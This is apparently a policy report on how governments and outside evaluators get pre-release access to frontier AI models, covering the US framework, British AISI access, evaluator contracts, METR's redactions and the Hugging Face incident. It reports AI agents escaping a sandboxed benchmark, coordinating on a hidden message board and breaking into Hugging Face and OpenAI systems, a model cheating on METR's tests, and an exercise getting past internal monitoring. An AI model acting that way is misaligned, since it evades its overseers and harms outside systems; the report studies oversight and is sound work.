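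Other parts of the order suggest what the government would do with the month. They direct agencies to strengthen their own defences and set up a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. They also tell the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A government with a strong hacking model could use it to find and fix flaws in these systems before anyone else could use the model to attack them. A month may not be long enough for this. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order*.

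The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The large companies liked it. ARY News' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* quoted a Google executive calling the order an important step forward and Sam Altman saying it got "the balance right".

Ten days later the administration showed that it had other ways to control a release. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive on 12 June, telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because complying selectively was too difficult. The government cited national security, and the two sides disagreed about how serious a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards)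 was. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would know that the government might intervene in the release even if it refused.

#### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, tportal's Croatian account of reporting by Axios, adds that the White House would share its criteria for covered models and its method of measuring cyber capability only with developers and researchers who needed them. An official said the White House could choose not to publish a document even if it was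 unclassified.

On 4 August, officials told a handful of companies that the framework would stay private and that they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knows the questions could train its model to score just under the threshold, and a list of the abilities that most worry the NSA would be useful to attackers. But these reasons don't explain why the rest of the framework is secret, since its terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners would hardly help an attacker break into a network.

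Companies that had not been briefed on the framework objected that they would have to decide whether to hand over their most valuable product without having read the terms. Some might therefore stay out. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way, which would make it familiar to the large developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview. They have more reason than most to want the rules in advance, because they cannot take back published weights if the government objects, whereas a company that sells access to a model can restrict it later.

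Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Organisations on the left and right signed a joint letter asking for the framework's release. They warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

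The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's dual role. The director has a leading part in setting the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company can't tell why the government passed it over. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria and federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from AI developers. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, does fund them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking.

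In early October the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On 3 December administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

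### Britain loses its place and gets it back

AISI had been the most successful government body outside the United States at getting early access to models. The British government set it up in 2023 and had backed it with £360 million by May 2026. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described working with AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only non-US government organisation to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had also had access to Fable before its release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

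British officials were already worried about how long their access to the newest models would last. In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same underlying model, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone could use Fable, but Anthropic limited Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to certain US organisations. AISI could therefore test only Fable, with its safeguards on. AISI had a particular reason to want access to Mythos 5.1 because, as Kelly noted, it had recently published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

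Anthropic did not say why it had left AISI out. The company announced that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Some officials in London suspected that the US government had asked the company to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation at the time.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed the matter in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had already complained, in a letter dated 7 September, that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet his committee (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also pointed out that AISI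 had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He argued that AISI's relationships with companies let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted by Mint. This was a fair defence of the institute's overall coverage, but it didn't help with Mythos 5.1, because testing one company's model reveals little about how another's will behave.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, adding that "this has been our policy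 with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict this, but both can be true if the US government finished with Astra first and OpenAI left the British some time before launch. If a company releases a model as soon as the US review ends, however, an ally waiting its turn gets nothing it couldn't have had as a customer. The models at issue in ITPro's account, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, so by then it no longer mattered who got to test them first.

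The British government played down the dispute in public. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, it said that Britain worked closely with the United States and that no country could tackle these risks alone. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week proposing that AISI take a leading role in AI safety. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

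On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Both the request and the reversal were informal decisions, so the administration could change its mind again. Later in October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

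The best evidence that access resumed came on 1 December, when AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the newer model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. Both models solved "Zero Energy", a simulated corporate network that AISI had spent five months building and expected to use for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used $50 worth of tokens. The simulation had no human defenders, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against helping with attacks. AISI still described the result as the minimum the models could do, because they had carried out original security research that it hadn't seen from a model before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

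The December results show that AISI has early access to OpenAI's models. They don't show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing, because AISI planned to run the test on other companies' models later. But Anthropic has relaxed the terms for customers. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the newest version to vetted security and life-science organisations through application programmes, without the explicit limit to US organisations that applied to 5.1.

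### What other governments got

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to Britain's AISI, but AISI was the only one of them to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. Anthropic has since extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, but these use the model to find flaws in their own systems, not to investigate whether it behaves safely. Some of what they learn may reach their governments.

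The EU has had more success getting access to models as a user than as a tester. ENISA, which helps protect European networks, eventually got Mythos 5. The AI Office, which is supposed to evaluate the models, has no publicly confirmed early access to any Mythos model. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the legal power to demand access, which neither AISI nor CAISI has. But a legal demand is a slow way to get a model that the company will replace in two months.

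### One holder, a queue or joint testing

The events of September could have led to any of three arrangements. In the first, only the United States tests unreleased models. In the second, allies test them after the United States has finished. In the third, joint testing, two or more governments have the model at the same time and share at least some of their findings. The choice of arrangement affects how long a release waits, how much work the testers repeat, how likely the model or its secrets are to leak, and how likely someone is to catch an error.

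| | One holder | Queue | Joint testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | One review | The reviews add up | The longest single review |
| Duplicated work | None | High, unless the first tester passes on its results | Low if the testers share tools, high if each builds its own |
| Leak risk | Lowest | Rises as each tester joins | Highest from the start |
| Chance of catching an error | Lowest | Higher, if later testers get their turn before release | Highest, if the testers work separately |

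The published testing periods suggest how much a queue could delay a release. Before Claude Opus 4.5 came out, AISI had eight days to test it and CAISI had one week. Those tests would take fifteen days one after the other, compared with eight if run at the same time. If the US government used the full 30 days that the executive order allows, AISI's eight days would bring the total to 38. Few developers would hold a finished model that long while competitors released theirs, so the last tester would probably lose its turn. The main weakness of a queue is that every government gets access on paper, but the last one depends on the first finishing early and on the company being willing to wait.

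A second tester is more useful the more its methods differ from the first's. Suppose one agency has a 60% chance of noticing a particular dangerous behaviour. A second, equally good agency whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would notice 60% of what the first missed, raising the combined chance to 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). But if the second agency runs the same tests in the same way, it will mostly miss the same things, and the chance stays close to 60%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published how often CAISI or AISI misses something.

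Some duplicated work is therefore worth paying for, because two governments that each write their own tests are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. But there is a limit. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a test that a model beat at the first attempt, and a country with a smaller institute could hardly do that repeatedly. A sensible compromise would be for agencies to share the expensive simulated networks, each design their own attempts to draw out bad behaviour, and compare results only at the end. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that AISI already publishes methods and findings on Inspect, its open-source testing platform, so other governments can use part of its work without asking. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and the executive order provides for sharing its assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention allied governments.

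A queue offers limited protection against leaks, because by the end as many governments have had access to the model as in joint testing. It does give the first government time to fix its own systems before the others get access. Keeping the model on the company's own servers and letting testers connect to it reduces the risk of theft in all three arrangements, but a tester could still misuse its access or leak the flaws it found.

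The risk also depends on how well the companies protect the model. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher recounts. If he is right, a spy agency would probably target the developer before AISI, so leaving AISI out would remove only a small part of the risk. Irving's past work at AISI means he is not a neutral judge of whether it should have access, but he was talking about the companies' security, not defending the institute.

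### Who should go first

The best argument for the US position is that a model without safeguards is a weapon as well as something to test. The first country to have it can use it to break into other countries' systems or to repair its own. Washington therefore has a reason to protect American networks before giving anyone else access, even a close ally. There is little reason to assume that a government would use such access only for safety research. AISI passes its findings to the rest of the British government. Burnham saw its December results before they were public, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, issued advice based on them.

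This argument justifies a temporary head start. The executive order limits it to 30 days, but the September request, as officials described it to reporters, lasted until the US government was satisfied. The argument is also stronger for some systems than for others. If the US government finds a flaw in a widely used program and the maker fixes it, allies that use the program benefit too. In October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used across the web. But the US government is unlikely to check the benefits system of another country's welfare ministry.

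The allies can point to attacks on systems of that kind. During training, an OpenAI model got into files on an Australian government website, one of the first known cases of an AI agent breaking into a public agency's system by itself. In late November an AI-assisted attack took down many of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The attackers have not been identified. Early testing by AISI might not have prevented either incident, but people outside the United States bear part of the risk from models that only American officials can examine. After the June export directive, the European Commission called security a shared problem and warned against measures that discriminate against partners.

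The allies also have a practical argument, which I find stronger than the one about fairness. In the autumn of 2026 the US government's testing centre had no permanent director, a small budget and no recent publications. AISI was larger and was publishing its work. If the United States had been the only government with access to GPT-6.2 Astra, British companies would probably not have read in December that an unguarded model could get through a simulated corporate network in five hours. They would also not have had the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

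Britain had commercial and diplomatic motives too. Officials told the Financial Times that they feared economic damage if the country fell behind in access to the best models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" on global AI standards and to make the subject the main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027. It would be hard for Britain to act as a broker if its own institute had to wait for American permission. These motives don't weaken the case for a second tester, but they help explain why Britain lobbied for its own access and has not publicly asked for the same access for Canada, Japan or the EU.

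## Contract terms and what evaluators can publish

Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio work at a developer's invitation, under a contract that limits what they may see and say. Evaluators quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) say no common standard governs these contracts or the resulting reports. Companies rarely publish the contracts, but evaluators' disclosures and some press reports show the main clauses. Most of these clauses have a good purpose but can still change what the public reads.

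### The clauses

The developer chooses the evaluator, which lets it keep out people who can't protect a secret or don't know how to test a frontier model. It has few to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The choice can affect the result even when every evaluator is honest. If five evaluators would read the same evidence differently, the company can hire the most lenient one, and the public won't hear about the other four. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two new state laws on AI auditors, raised the conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

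The scope clause limits the work to particular models, risks or questions. It also protects the evaluator, since nobody can fairly blame it for missing a danger it had no chance to examine. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* recommends that reports state which claim the evaluation was set up to test, such as whether a model can plausibly do something or how well a safeguard resists attack. This is good advice because readers easily mistake a narrow result for a general clearance. The scope can also leave out risks the company overlooked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes outside assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or safety claims. An evaluator hired to confirm claims starts from the company's list, which won't include those risks.

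Short access periods also limit what evaluators can test. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra and reduced its assessment to fit. NPR reports that it then got four days.

Confidentiality clauses protect trade secrets and unannounced products. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a term would be ordinary in most industries, but in AI the confidential information often includes what the evaluator came to examine, such as an unreleased model's capabilities or how often it misbehaved in internal use.

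An evaluator's own secrecy rules also limit what it can say publicly. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could use such denials to work out which models it does have. When they comment on developers, they must rely on public information. If a newspaper says no AI can do something that a METR researcher has watched an unreleased model do, the researcher can only argue the point from public evidence or say nothing. The secrecy within METR also means that fewer colleagues can check the raw results.

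Developers usually see a draft before publication and can correct mistakes, which matters when an outsider has had only a few weeks to understand a company's internal data. Evaluators can also influence a company's report by commenting on its drafts. METR (2025) reviewed drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions, which probably improved them, but readers of the final versions can't tell what either side persuaded the other to drop.

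A right to comment on a draft is much weaker than a right to approve it. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, and says that developers have no authority to redact results to hide unfavourable findings. But Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic placed SecureBio in the first of three tiers of outside evaluators, whose members need Anthropic's approval to publish. A company with that right can block a whole report, so it doesn't need to redact unfavourable findings. Anthropic has said that it requires approval for new evaluators while they learn how its models work, and that it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

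Redaction clauses can protect the public as well as the company. A report that explained exactly how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish, and SecureBio removes such material on its own initiative. Redaction becomes a problem when a company removes facts that are commercially valuable but that readers also need to judge the risk. In the October 2026 talks, Anthropic and OpenAI sought control over embedded evaluators' publications partly because of this overlap.

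A developer may want the right to stop an evaluation if it fears a leak, and an evaluator may want the same right if it can't do the work properly. Such exits can distort the public record when nobody has to disclose them. SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if it thinks the company might misuse its tests. It also bans companies from training models on its questions, withholds some questions entirely, and reports only summary scores so that developers can't tune models to particular questions.

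Payment lets an evaluator hire people without depending on donors. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, never accepts money that depends on the result, and discloses in its public reports whether it was paid. METR accepts free model usage but no fees. METR says the free usage is significant and supports its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Losing it would therefore interrupt work unrelated to the company being evaluated. In one report, quoted by NPR, METR disclosed that this free usage and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

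### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March, relaxed several of these terms at once. Each company shared its best internal model and information on how it used and monitored AI and how fast its capabilities were improving. METR does not say in its summary how much each company shared or whether one was more forthcoming than another.

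METR combined this with its own tests of public and internal models, published reports, and findings from a separate exercise, started by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which METR tried to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring. It sorted six key facts by whether they concerned AI agents' means, motive or opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. In response to their comments, it made minor corrections and added some information. METR published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

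None of the companies could veto the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, because earlier arrangements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But each company could still remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. For example, METR could publish the conclusion that AI agents might start a rogue deployment, but a company could keep out a particular incident that supported it.

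The companies could also leave without the public finding out, at any point before they approved disclosure of their information. Because the private reports came first, a company could read what METR had found about it and then withdraw. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst findings had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies and had no way to tell that there had been six. Nothing indicates that this happened, but a silent withdrawal would leave no public sign.

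METR was unusually open about how the need for good relations affected its work. It said this was one reason it offered silent exit and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Careful writers drop weak and marginal claims anyway, but METR applied this test with a relationship in mind, so it might have been more likely to keep an equally weak flattering claim.

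METR stood by its conclusions and said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The main conclusion was about the industry as a whole, so removing a few details about one company was unlikely to overturn it. But the pilot was much less useful for learning which company monitored its agents worst. METR deliberately avoided inviting that comparison, and the redactions would have made it difficult.

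Allowing silent exit may also have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in an assessment with no established template. A stricter contract might have produced a more accountable report on only one company, or no report. METR said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

### What a redaction statement tells a reader

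The pilot report opens with what METR calls a redaction summary statement, according to which the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the companies removed two sentences or half the evidence. The statement reveals no secrets because it describes only the importance of the removed material.

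METR decided what counted as important, and called this a subjective judgement. It said companies had removed a number of interesting details supporting its key claims, but it did not think these removals required an explicit note or a "qualified" statement, meaning one that warns readers about significant redactions. The statement also covers only what METR saw, so if a company never showed METR a damaging log, METR could not report that it was missing. The statement applies to the participating companies, so it would not cover one that had left.

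METR heavily qualified its statement in its November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic cut much of the evidence behind them. In the statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposted in German, METR also said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. METR supplied a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

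The missing evidence mattered especially because, according to METR, much of it allowed several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An outsider who saw the evidence might have reached a different view, so METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The blogger thezvi noted that the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI research, which readers would need to forecast whether the acceleration will continue. Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts for Anthropic, acknowledged in the post quoted by ETV Bharat that they made METR's work harder to check.

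A redaction statement may also fail to cover evidence that a developer left out when writing the main report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reported that the Anthropic document under review contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked METR to comment. However, the document relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

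### What a damaging finding costs

The hope of future access could affect an evaluator's decision to publish. To illustrate how, this report uses its own simple mathematical model with invented numbers.

Suppose that an evaluator has a finding that would embarrass a developer. Publishing it brings a benefit B, measured by whatever the evaluator cares about. Access to the developer's models is worth V a year, starting next year. If the evaluator publishes, there is a chance p that the developer ends this access for good. The discount factor d is how much a benefit next year counts compared with the same benefit now, so with d = 0.8 next year's access counts for 80% of its face value, the year after for 64%, and so on. All the future years together are worth

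dV + d²V + d³V + … = dV/(1 − d).

An evaluator that stays quiet keeps all of this. One that publishes gets B but risks the future access with probability p, so it gains by publishing only if

B > p × dV/(1 − d).

With p = 0.25, d = 0.8 and V = 1, future access is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a quarter of that is 1. The evaluator would therefore publish a finding only if it were worth more than a full year of access. Changing the contract terms moves this threshold.

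| Situation | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.25 × 4 | 1 |
| Developer guarantees access for the next three years | 0.25 × 0.8⁴/0.2 | 0.51 |
| Lasting guarantee that cuts the chance of exclusion to 5% | 0.05 × 4 | 0.2 |
| Access spread equally over four developers, and only the offended one withdraws it | 0.25 × 4 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same, but each of the other three has an even chance of following | 0.25 × 4 × 0.625 | 0.63 |
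| Evaluator gives the future more weight (d = 0.9) | 0.25 × 9 | 2.25 |

A three-year guarantee roughly halves the threshold because the evaluator can lose access only from the fourth year. A complete guarantee would reduce p to zero, and the evaluator would publish any finding with a positive benefit. Working with several developers also lowers the threshold, as long as they don't retaliate together and the evaluator can do its work with access to the others. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but access to Google's models would not help it answer a question about Anthropic's. If access to each developer were worth 1 on its own, the threshold would stay at 1 however many developers METR worked with.

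Less intuitively, the last row shows that an evaluator that cares more about the long run holds back more, because it has more to lose. Good intentions don't remove this pressure, because the value of access includes the good that the evaluator expects its future reports to do. An evaluator can sincerely decide to soften a paragraph now to keep its access next year. In their account of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research described a similar worry that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident.

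How likely evaluators think they are to be excluded also matters. After AISI lost early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, other evaluators could reasonably have suspected retaliation for the institute's unflattering account of Mythos 5, until the White House's request became public weeks later.

The model leaves out two things that favour publication. A developer that cuts off a well-known evaluator after a critical report would attract bad publicity, which should make p lower for METR than for a small, little-known organisation. And an evaluator known for publishing hard findings may attract more donors and trust. The model also treats publication as a yes-or-no decision, while the pilot shows that the pressure can affect smaller choices about wording and which redactions to fight. Those choices involve low-benefit findings, which the model predicts an evaluator will drop first.

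### Funders and former colleagues

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, made the same point to Reuters, saying that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that it comes at a cost. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

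Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines who pays the evaluators and where their staff come from. The essay maps the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, and argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Putting a nonprofit between the investor and the evaluator does not obviously remove the investor's influence, and Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about the same structure in oil or tobacco. The essay applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

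METR's disclosures support part of this. It works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, gave NPR the usual reply that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies. He has a point in a field this small, but that doesn't make the ties harmless.

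METR's reply on money is stronger. It relies on donations and refuses those made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR therefore doesn't need fees from developers, though it still depends on them for access to their models.

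Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist but offers little evidence on whether they changed any finding. The ties might create opposing pressures, since a donor with shares in an AI company would presumably prefer a reassuring report, while a charity devoted to catastrophic risk might prefer an alarming one. METR has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to its hosts, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating on METR's tests. This is some evidence against simple capture, but it isn't conclusive, because outsiders don't see any findings that METR softened or dropped.

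### AEF-1

The evaluators' most concrete response to their critics is AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the evaluators wrote the standard they apply to themselves.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, groups its main requirements under access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information. In practice, SecureBio asks for models close to the version the company will release and for versions without safety filters. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports, and discloses which versions it had access to and for how long. It also says when its access was too limited to support a judgement or when redactions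 materially affected the conclusions.

AEF-1 can't make a developer provide any of this, but it can reveal a shortfall. The standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The public knows SecureBio had only four with GPT-6 Astra because SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) checks the 19-page document for conflicts it would miss. Section 2.2 requires that the company under evaluation did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts clearly. Most of the gaps are in the checklist items that follow, which cover particular conflicts.

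One checklist question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found that METR answered no in its November report on Anthropic, although one of its evaluators had been discussing a job there. METR disclosed the job talks in the report's disclosure section, but the checklist question did not catch the conflict. Medical and scientific journals handle this with a time window. *PNAS*, for example, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. The Forum could adopt this rule immediately, although many evaluators would then have to report a recent job at an AI company.

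Another gap is that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but section 2.2 does not bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nobody has shown that Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. But if Goodfire finds something damaging at OpenAI, Anthropic could benefit, and OpenAI would have an easy reason to dismiss the finding. Heart associations in the United States deal with a similar problem by letting panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote.

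Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. This would be harder to fix, because evaluators would need to know the holdings of every foundation and wealthy individual that supports them. A rule limited to the largest donors would probably cover most of the stakes that matter.

A checklist can't stop a developer from making future access depend on an evaluator's findings. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, says that evaluators should not accept any payment "or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". Read broadly, this covers an invitation to evaluate the next model. But a developer never has to say that the invitation depends on a good report. After a bad one, it can decline to invite the evaluator back and blame the release schedule, which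 leaves the evaluator with nothing to refuse or disclose.

Changing who pays evaluators does not solve this either. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund, so that no evaluator depends on one company's fee. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea, because pollution auditors there reported more truthfully once they were paid from a central pool and assigned to factories at random. But it is the random assignment that bears on access, since a pooled fund alone would still let developers choose their evaluators. METR, which already takes no fees, would be in much the same position as before.

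METR wrote years ago, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that outside evaluators need formal arrangements and access commitments, and that it did not have them yet. The 2026 pilot gave METR far more access than it had then, but only for one exercise. When METR published the results, it called its plan to repeat the assessment in late 2026 tentative.

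## The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

A developer also sets the terms when outsiders investigate an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards off. The agents, each a separate run of a model with its own workspace, were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. About 1,200 of them found each other on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mostly between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. It then let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation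 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms they worked under.

### The terms

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the benchmark had contributed to the incident.

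The other six resemble questions that METR had just proposed for such cases. But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wanted investigators to ask how the motives behind misbehaviour arose from training and deployment. The agreement left out training, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes.

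OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to an internal service and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could check the end date because Hugging Face had published its own account, which matched the agents' records. Checking the start date was out of scope, and nearly all the records the investigators received dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded May, when agents in training had begun leaving each other messages, and 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems.

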